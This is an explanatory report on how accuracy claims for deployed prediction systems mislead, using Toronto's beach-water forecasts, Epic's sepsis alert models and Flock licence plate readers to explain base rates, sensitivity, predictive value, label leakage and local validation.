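# Unverified accuracy claims for AI in critical infrastructure and public decisions

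## What an accuracy figure says and what it leaves out

An accuracy claim is a statement by an AI system's developer, seller or operator about how often the system is right. Hospitals, police forces, welfare agencies and transport firms have deployed AI systems based on accuracy claims that nobody independent had checked where the systems were to be used. "AI" is a loose label here that includes fixed rules, regressions (formulas that weight a handful of inputs to produce a prediction) and large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

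Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure quickly harms everyone who depends on them, including power, water, transport, health care, finance and communications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, lists energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms among the critical environments in which an AI system may operate. A public decision is high-stakes when a mistake by a public body, or a company working for one, can deprive people of liberty, income or medical care, or endanger their safety. Whether to open a beach for swimming is a modest example. Toronto's use of software for this decision is unusually easy to check because the city kept testing the water while it relied on the software to forecast the results.

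### Toronto's beaches in 2022

Toronto considers water unsafe when it holds more than 100 *E. coli* bacteria per 100 millilitres. A laboratory needs up to a day to count them, so for years Toronto Public Health used the previous day's sample to decide whether to open beaches. This worked well at most beaches but badly at Sunnyside and Marie Curtis Park East, where contamination is most frequent. In June 2022 the department began using forecasts for those two beaches from Cann Forecast, a Montreal startup whose model estimates bacteria levels from past tests and from weather data such as rainfall, temperature and wind. The contract was worth CA$30,000, and the city took no competing bids because officials believed the firm was the only known vendor.

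According to The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022), the firm's website promised "real-time water quality advisories that are 90% accurate on average". The essay *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* puts the claim at over 90%. WWF-Canada's profile of the firm, *CANN Forecast*, gives the figure as "90% more accurate than traditional methods", which is a different claim because it compares two methods without giving the accuracy of either. None of these statements specifies which beaches and seasons the figure covers, or how many of the days were unsafe.

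The Information then compared the forecasts with the city's water samples. At Sunnyside, 50 days that summer were unsafe and 44 were safe. The model identified 19 of the 50 unsafe days, so the beach stayed open on 31 days when it should have closed. If the city had kept using the previous day's sample, it would have missed 23 unsafe days. The model was right on at most 63 of the 94 days, or 67%, and only if it was right on all 44 safe days. Toronto Public Health confirmed the Sunnyside analysis.

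By August, a local water group, Swim Drink Fish, had compared the forecasts with test results and counted 30 wrong forecasts, about half of the total. While the season was still running, the department told the Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022) that the model was nonetheless "a significant improvement" on traditional testing, and that a bad sample from yesterday does not prove that the water is bad today. That last point is fair, but The Information's count allowed for the lag, and the old method still missed fewer unsafe days. Five days after the newspaper's story, officials discovered that the Sunnyside forecasts had been using faulty weather data. They fixed the fault too late to change the season's results.

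The department also replied that its staff, not the software, made the final decision on each beach. According to city data, the posted flags always matched the model's forecasts. This is consistent with automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, but the flags alone cannot establish why staff followed the forecasts. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* faults the city for never checking the deployed model's performance over the summer. Isabel Fleisher of Swim Drink Fish, however, recalls the manager in charge telling her in mid-July that the department knew of problems with the predictions. In either case, the city could have used the laboratory's daily results to check the forecasts.

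The City of Toronto went back to laboratory tests in 2023. It announced on its *About Beach Water Quality* page that it aimed to have an improved model running by summer 2025. In November 2026, the city's beach page described daily sampling and no predictive model, and Toronto Public Health (2025) did not include beaches in its account of current and planned AI projects.

### How a useless program can be 90% accurate

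If 10 days in a 100-day season are unsafe, a program that outputs "safe" every morning is 90% accurate but misses all 10 unsafe days.

The arithmetic depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the cases the system sees that contain what it is looking for. In the invented season the base rate is 10%. At Sunnyside it was 53%, so the same do-nothing program would have been right on only 47% of days. The base rate also depends on the limit an authority sets. Ontario's provincial limit is 200 bacteria per 100 millilitres, twice Toronto's. Under Ontario's limit, fewer days count as unsafe, so the do-nothing program is more accurate even though the water is the same.

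Published beach models show the same effect. Heasley, Sanchez and colleagues (2021) reviewed 53 studies of freshwater beaches, most of them using ordinary linear regression, in *Systematic review of predictive models of microbial water quality*. One set of models for Lake Rotorua in New Zealand was between 97% and 100% accurate, but the models caught at most half of the unsafe days, and in some cases none. A model for a site on the Cuyahoga River in Ohio was 90% accurate and caught every unsafe day but misclassified every safe one. It must therefore have flagged every day as unsafe, and about nine in ten days at that site must have been unsafe.

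Two measures pull apart what accuracy runs together. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. For the Toronto model at Sunnyside it was 19 out of 50, or 38%, against 54% for the previous day's sample. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged, here the safe days on which the beach stays open. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the base rate:

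accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

When real cases are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity, the share of non-cases correctly identified. A system can therefore miss most of the real cases it was bought to detect and lose little accuracy.

Most systems produce a score, such as a predicted bacteria count or a probability, rather than a yes or no. Somebody then chooses the threshold above which the system raises an alert or declares a match. A lower threshold catches more real cases but sets off more false alarms. The choice matters at beaches. *Predicting E. coli concentrations using limited qPCR deployments at Chicago beaches* (Lucius, Rose and colleagues, 2018) reports that the statistical models managers use in place of tests underestimate the days with high bacteria, which are the days the models are meant to catch.

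Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the system scores a random real case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One study in the review by Heasley and colleagues tested 14 regression methods at seven beaches in Wisconsin and got values from 0.58 to 0.76. The best method would therefore rank a random unsafe day above a random safe day about three times in four. An AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it measures only ranking. It doesn't show how many cases the system misses at the threshold in use, or whether its stated probabilities match how often the events occur (calibration).

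### What an alert is worth

The person who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a system's alerts that are real cases. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real. It flags 80 of the real cases and 10% of the other 900, which makes 90 false alarms. Of the 170 alerts, 80 are real, so the PPV is 47%.

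Now keep the system exactly as it is and change only how common the real cases are.

| Base rate | Real cases flagged, per 1,000 | False alarms, per 1,000 | PPV | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 89% | 90% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 90% | 99% |

As real cases become rarer, accuracy rises slightly and the alerts become nearly worthless. At a base rate of 1%, a police officer or nurse using a system truthfully advertised as 90% accurate could investigate about twelve false alarms for each real case it flagged. If a developer tests the system on a sample in which half the cases are real, a customer with a 1% base rate can learn almost nothing from the resulting accuracy figure about how many alerts will be false. To estimate that, the customer needs the sensitivity, the specificity and a decent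 estimate of the local base rate.

### What counts as correct

Even an accuracy figure from local tests depends on what the tester counts as correct. The Windsor-Essex County Health Unit, also in Ontario, ran its own beach model at four beaches in 2025 and checked it against 55 water tests. Its *2025 Predictive Modeling Program Evaluation* (2026) reports that 93% of predictions had "optimal or moderate" validity. The model rates each day as low, moderate or high risk, and the water tests classify it as open, warning or closure. The two matched in 21 of the 55 cases (38%). In another 30, the model was slightly too high or too low, and the evaluation rated these "moderate". Only the other four predictions, which were at the opposite end of the scale from the test result, counted as poor.

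Under that scoring, a program that gave "moderate risk" every day would have scored 100%, because its forecast could never be at the opposite end of the scale from the actual risk. The health unit did publish the full breakdown, and only five of the 30 near misses erred on the dangerous side. Its routine water samples also took precedence over the model on closures, which gave swimmers in Windsor a protection that swimmers at Sunnyside lacked. But two 2026 publications repeated the claim of accuracy without the breakdown. Windsor News Today's *Improved beach monitoring system successful in 2025* (2026) carried a description of the model's validation as "very accurate". In June 2026 the Windsor-Essex County Health Unit's memo *Predictive Modeling Program Expanded to Pelee Island's East Park Beach* (2026) cited the model's "demonstrated accuracy" in announcing its extension to another beach.

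### Who ran the test, and on what data

A developer's own test is the weakest evidence, especially when it reuses the data used to build the system, because a model can fit the quirks of that data and perform poorly on any other. External validation tests the system on data from places or times not used to build it. Local validation tests it on the deploying organisation's own cases before anyone acts on the output. A system that passes external validation in one city may still need local validation in another.

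Heasley and colleagues found that 21 of the 53 beach studies they reviewed, or 40%, had not validated their models at all. On the Cuyahoga, researchers built a model for one site and tried it there in a new season, where it was 81% accurate and beat the previous day's test. At two other sites on the same river, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 91%, and it did not beat the previous day's test at either one. For a beach manager, whether a model improves on the method already in use matters more than whether its accuracy is 81% or 91%. Models often do improve on existing methods. Nineteen studies in the review measured accuracy, which averaged 81%, and in all but one of them the models were more accurate than traditional methods. Toronto's summer shows that a good record elsewhere was not enough to rely on, but it doesn't prove that forecasting bacteria is hopeless.

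A system can also perform worse after a sound test because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was tested on and those it meets in use. Another set of Cuyahoga models outperformed the previous day's test for two years but not in the third. Nobody had changed the models, but the third year was unusually wet compared with the conditions they were built on, which may explain the result.

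Some errors do not show up in any of these tests because the system is scored against a proxy label, a recorded stand-in, such as a billing code, for the outcome that matters. Health officials, for example, care about the viruses, bacteria and parasites that make swimmers ill, but they count *E. coli* because testing for all of them every day is not feasible. *E. coli* is a good proxy in fresh water, where it is strongly linked to stomach illness, but a model that predicted it perfectly would still predict illness imperfectly. Where the link between the proxy and the outcome is weaker, a system can score very well and still predict the outcome poorly.

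### The presumption that deployed systems work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the usual starting point for this idea, argues that critics, scholars and policymakers, like buyers, take AI performance on trust. They debate AI without first asking whether a given system does its job at all. Guidelines on "trustworthy AI" focus on how to get the public to trust these systems and assume the systems have earned it. Fairness researchers look for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which presumes that the unadjusted system was accurate. A right to an explanation, if it is meant to help people do better next time, is useful only if the model behind the decision is sound. Raji and colleagues also argue that people will disagree about how to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh,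 and the evidence against it is harder to dispute. Toronto supports this last point, since the health department confirmed the count that discredited its own model.

To show how systems fail, they took a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into four classes by cause.

A task is impossible if no system could do it, either because the idea is baseless, as with inferring "criminality" from a face, or because the necessary data do not exist. Raji and colleagues put much predictive policing in the second group, because police records show where officers looked and what victims reported rather than where crime occurred.

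Engineering failures come from design, construction or missing safeguards. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams on behalf of visa applicants. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to validate the results. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Idaho built a formula for disabled people's care allowances after discarding two-thirds of its records as faulty.

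Post-deployment failures appear only under conditions that a system's makers did not plan for, such as a change of lighting, a deliberate attack or an unexpected use. Communication failures are false or inflated statements about what a system can do. For example, the accounting startup ScaleFactor sold software that would supposedly replace bookkeepers, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

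Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap, and the Toronto model fits at least two of them because of its faulty weather feed and its 90% claim. The collection is drawn from incidents that journalists and others thought worth recording, so it shows how systems fail but not how often. Its 283 selected failures are therefore not enough to support the paper's opening line, "Deployed AI systems often do not work". Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that some regulators never shared the presumption, and cite the US Food and Drug Administration's emphasis on performance in medical software.

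Much has changed since 2022, particularly for general-purpose systems such as language models. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, define reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. They report that it has generally improved since January 2025, with false or invented statements less common, but also conclude that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains". In medicine, they note that leading models pass exams, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Even careful testing before release can miss some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, because they may appear only once a system is in real use.

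## Hospital sepsis alerts: the Epic Sepsis Model

Toronto's forecasts failed when compared with a laboratory count that nobody disputed. Hospital sepsis alerts are harder to check because doctors do not fully agree on who has sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sepsis affects 1.7 million American adults a year, and common symptoms, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, can resemble other conditions. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less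 accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis after the fact but often cannot tell while it is unfolding.

### A score every 15 minutes

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used patient-record software from Epic Systems. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside that software, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each relevant item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small when they are being set, so that the model relies less on quirks of the data used to build it. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

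Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its customer documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, though nobody had independently validated its performance. The Michigan researchers who later tested it attributed its adoption to loose federal regulation and to how easily it fitted into hospitals' existing software, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at Michigan's health system, which had a licence for the model.

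### The first large outside test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so the PPV was 12% and staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. It classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, whereas a program that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

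An alert is most useful when staff have not already noticed the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, of whom 60% still got timely antibiotics and roughly 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients whose treatment was late, the group that stood to gain most from a warning.

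Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's statement to Jercich, which objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning needed before real use. Epic also said the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff, though suitable for a rapid response team (which goes to patients who are getting worse) that wanted to flag many possible cases. In a fuller version of the statement, published in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic added that customers could see the complete formula and that the model had identified patients up to four hours before clinicians did. It also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

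Epic's objection to the threshold is weak. A threshold of six is within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen it for its own alerts. More importantly, a different threshold would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63. Epic has a better case on the 183 patients, since the model was meant to find them, but it produced 38 alerts for each one it found.

The model also fell short of Epic's figures outside Michigan. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's lowest figure at every hospital. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

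### How the gap arose

The trouble began with the label, because Epic counted a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis. Billing codes are only a proxy for sepsis, and Singh pointed out that hospitals and departments bill differently. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may have no billing code for it. If the label explains the trouble, the model should also do well when outsiders score it against diagnosis codes. Cull and colleagues scored it that way in 2023 and obtained an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

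Epic also needed a start time for each case and used the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. As Singh described it, the resulting model predicts the sepsis cases that clinicians noticed, at the moment they noticed them.

The formula then used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:15 the software registers the antibiotic order, which pushes the score past the alert threshold. At 2:45 the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. The model appears to have given half an hour's warning, but the doctor had acted 15 minutes before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage. The inputs contain information about the answer, so the model looks better than it would if it had to identify sepsis before the doctor suspected an infection.

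In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the cut-off time after which they ignored the model's predictions. They studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took the highest score before the cut-off from each stay. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis) as signs of treatment.

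| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The accuracy in the first row looks good, but it includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis. In the last row, the only one where the model could have given clinicians new information, it did no better than guessing. That row also covers the usual situation, since clinicians had ordered at least one of the four treatments or tests before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 85% of cases. The blood culture mattered most. The AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before it was ordered, compared with 0.61 for those made before fluids. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suggested in the University of Michigan's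 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

Leakage is only part of the explanation. Any model has less data to use early in a stay. Records contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by more (0.15 compared with 0.09), which fits with leakage, but the comparison suggests that much of the loss comes from sparse data and a harder task. A separate study of data from 2019 and 2020 likewise concluded that the model appeared to predict sepsis long after clinicians had acted on their own suspicion (*Epic's sepsis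 model less timely, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

### Epic's reply on definitions

Epic began work on a second version of the model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition". Epic had by then adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that it said did not exist when it developed the first model.

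The dates partly support this. Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, after the period from which Epic drew its data but two years before Epic released the first version of the model. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. He said the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that a definition based on billing codes was not the one that mattered to patients. This difference can explain why two honest tests produced such different numbers. It does not make the model useful as an early warning, because a hospital gains little from an alert about sepsis that its doctors are already treating.

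### Version 2 in four health systems

The second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients and were using its alerts. For each system, the researchers set a threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the model's other results.

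| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity at 60% sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV, per patient | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PPV, per prediction, next four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

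On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14, and version 2 performed better at every site and threshold. Most of the leakage problem also seems to be gone. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. The results also supported Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86.

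The alerts were still mostly false. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 60% of them, or about 25. It also flagged 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or about 163. In the formula for PPV:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but OHSU had the highest PPV. At MetroHealth, the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, and wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at OHSU. But sepsis was more than three times as common at OHSU, so a larger share of its alerts were real. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been real instead of a fifth. A hospital that compares two products only by AUROCs measured at different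 hospitals could therefore choose the one that gives its nurses more false alarms.

The figures for single predictions are far lower because a prediction counts as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours of that score, while a patient-level alert counts as correct if sepsis follows at any later point in the stay. By the four-hour measure, staff would evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts for each real case. Thresholds also did not transfer between hospitals, since the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

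The exclusions also raise the reported sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because such scores are unstable. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, as they would for a doctor relying on the alert, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%.

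The definition of sepsis is another weakness. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only once clinicians have ordered a culture and antibiotics. A live alert may prompt those orders, which may then make the alert count as correct. Patients whom nobody treated for sepsis do not count as cases, even if they had it. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they found that sepsis rates at the four systems did not change after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the first problem was small.

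### The same model under three definitions

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody sees its output, so its alerts cannot influence the care later used to judge whether they were right. Dutta and colleagues ran one at nine hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, using a locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters in 2024. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis that American hospitals use for different purposes.

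A seller could truthfully quote any of three AUROCs for the model, depending on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for hospital quality reporting and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had used to train the model. It was 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, which is based on sustained antibiotic treatment alongside organ dysfunction.

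The definitions ranked differently on PPV. At thresholds that balanced false alarms against missed cases, 11.4% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the Medicare definition and 5.9% under the surveillance definition. The Medicare definition gave the best AUROC, but its PPV was well below Sepsis-3's, largely because it counted only 1.2% of encounters as sepsis, compared with 2.9% under Sepsis-3. No threshold brought the PPV above 50% under any definition.

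The Boston results on leakage are more mixed than those from the four health systems. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results support this for predictions made before blood cultures and antibiotics. For predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a measure that averages PPV across thresholds rose. Version 2 still takes medication records and procedures as inputs, so a hospital has good reason to repeat this check on its own data.

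### Counting patients or counting predictions

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) kept the definition of sepsis fixed and compared accuracy per patient with accuracy per prediction. They ran version 2 silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

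The per-patient method makes the model look more accurate. For a patient who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, so a false alarm two days earlier was not counted. For a patient who did not, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Stays without sepsis were also much shorter, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for stays with sepsis, which left less time for false alarms. Selecting scores this way requires knowing who later became septic and when, which a nurse looking at an alert does not know.

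The per-prediction AUROC at Tufts is also much lower than elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over eight hours, and the four health systems got 0.75 to 0.86 over four. Those models were all trained locally, which may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues' method may explain more of it. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, added little to the result.

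To limit the load on staff, many hospitals silence further alerts for a patient after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend the practice and found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early, which then suppresses the later, correct alert. Their result comes from one health system and an untuned model, but it means that a hospital should test the alert with the same muting it will use in practice.

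### Epic's other tools

Epic offers tools that predict several outcomes, including sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 outside studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for the five tools with more than one study. Three tools scored below the range that Epic had reported. The first sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. A model that predicts the need for end-of-life care had 0.76, against 0.89, and a model that predicts unplanned readmission had 0.70, against 0.73. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive-care transfer or death on the ward, did about as well as claimed, at 0.79 against 0.80. A tool that predicts missed appointments scored 0.62, against Epic's 0.77. That gap was larger than two of the three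 above, but the tool is not counted with them because Epic had published no range for it.

Some of these shortfalls deserve more weight than others. The readmission gap is small, and the pool includes a Swiss hospital and a group of 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital, for whom the model did no better than guessing. The sepsis pool draws on three papers, two of which come from Michigan and cover overlapping months, so they probably count some of the same patients twice. But none of the pool's 11 results reached 0.76. Results for every tool varied so much between sites that Patel and colleagues warn against using the averages to predict how a model will do at any one hospital. They advise hospitals to run the tools silently on their own patients first.

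Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models. It said the current sepsis model has built-in local training and that the four-system study had independently validated it. It also said it already advises customers to validate models locally.

That is a fair description of version 2, but many hospitals were not using it. Epic reported that in May 2025, 125 organisations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still on version 1, four years after the Michigan study and about three years after Epic released version 2.

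### Missed cases, false alarms and harm

The studies show that version 1 missed most sepsis cases at Michigan and that both versions produce many more false alarms than real ones. None of the studies measured how many patients the model harmed. A missed case harms a patient only if staff would have acted sooner without the software or with a better tool, and most of the patients missed in the 2021 study got their antibiotics on time. Kamran and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw staff away from sicker patients, but they did not measure either effect.

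There is also some evidence of benefit from a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients over five months to usual care with or without Epic's warning. MetroHealth reports that patients in the alert group got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial predates version 2, so a model that failed at Michigan may have helped patients in Cleveland. However, the trial tested more than the model's score, because the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* also describes how the team worked through every step and every person in the hospital's response to sepsis.

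Epic cited a larger effect in its response to the leakage study, saying that version 1 had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Becker's Hospital Review). That figure comes from the before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, which identified sepsis from billing codes. Dutta and colleagues point out that a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, so the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if no lives are saved.

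A 2026 study of the Deterioration Index had a more promising result. RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers University in New Jersey set up the index so that a high score automatically summoned a rapid response team. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this reduced mortality by 18%. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the same finding more cautiously, as an association. If the effect is real, a tool with a pooled AUROC of only 0.79 can still save lives when a team responds to it. Wong, Currey and colleagues had no data on whether version 2 of the sepsis model improved patient outcomes, and both they and Dutta and colleagues call for studies that measure this.

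## Police licence plate readers: Flock cameras in Roseville and Los Angeles

The accuracy of automated licence plate readers should be easy to measure, because anyone standing behind a car can check its plate. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, advertises more than 20 billion plate readings a month, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Flock has published several accuracy figures, but police officers can't reliably judge from any of them how often an alert is right.

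### From photograph to traffic stop

A roadside camera photographs a passing car. Software then reads the characters on the plate and compares them with a hot list, as Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* describes. A hot list contains the plates of stolen cars and of vehicles linked to crimes or missing people. If the characters match an entry, the system alerts the police, and an officer decides whether to stop the car.

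Flock supplies and maintains the cameras and the reading software. Police forces and other public agencies decide which plates go on a hot list and when they come off. The department that receives an alert is responsible for checking it before anyone stops the car. In Los Angeles, the alert does not include the reason a plate is on the list, so officers have to look it up, according to the Los Angeles Police Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026).

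### What Flock's figures measure

*Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an article by the public relations firm Red Banyan, lists three figures that Flock publishes for "optimal deployment conditions" and a fourth that the company gave in litigation. APH Networks' *Flock's AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates* mentions a score for counting vehicles, which Flock attributes to independent evaluations. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* quotes a claim from Flock's website about alerts.

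| Flock's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 98% | Passing vehicles whose plate the camera captures |
| Over 96% | Characters the software reads correctly |
| Over 97% | Plates the software assigns to the right state |
| 93% | Whole plates captured accurately |
| 96% | Vehicles counted correctly, whatever their plates |
| 9 in a million | Alerts that police flag as inaccurate |

Red Banyan treats the 96% for reading as a per-character figure. A seven-character plate is fully right only if all seven characters are. If errors are independent, the chance of that is:

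0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75

About one plate in four would therefore contain a mistake. That is far more than the 7% implied by Flock's claim of 93% accuracy for whole plates, which would require about 99% accuracy per character. In practice, errors are not independent, because dirt or glare can spoil several characters at once, so more plates are read fully correctly than the formula predicts. But for both figures to hold on the same set of plates, the misread plates would need to average four wrong characters out of seven. The misreads that police in Roseville, California, described were mix-ups of single digits, such as an 8 for a 9. The two figures more likely come from different tests, but Flock has not published the method or sample behind them.

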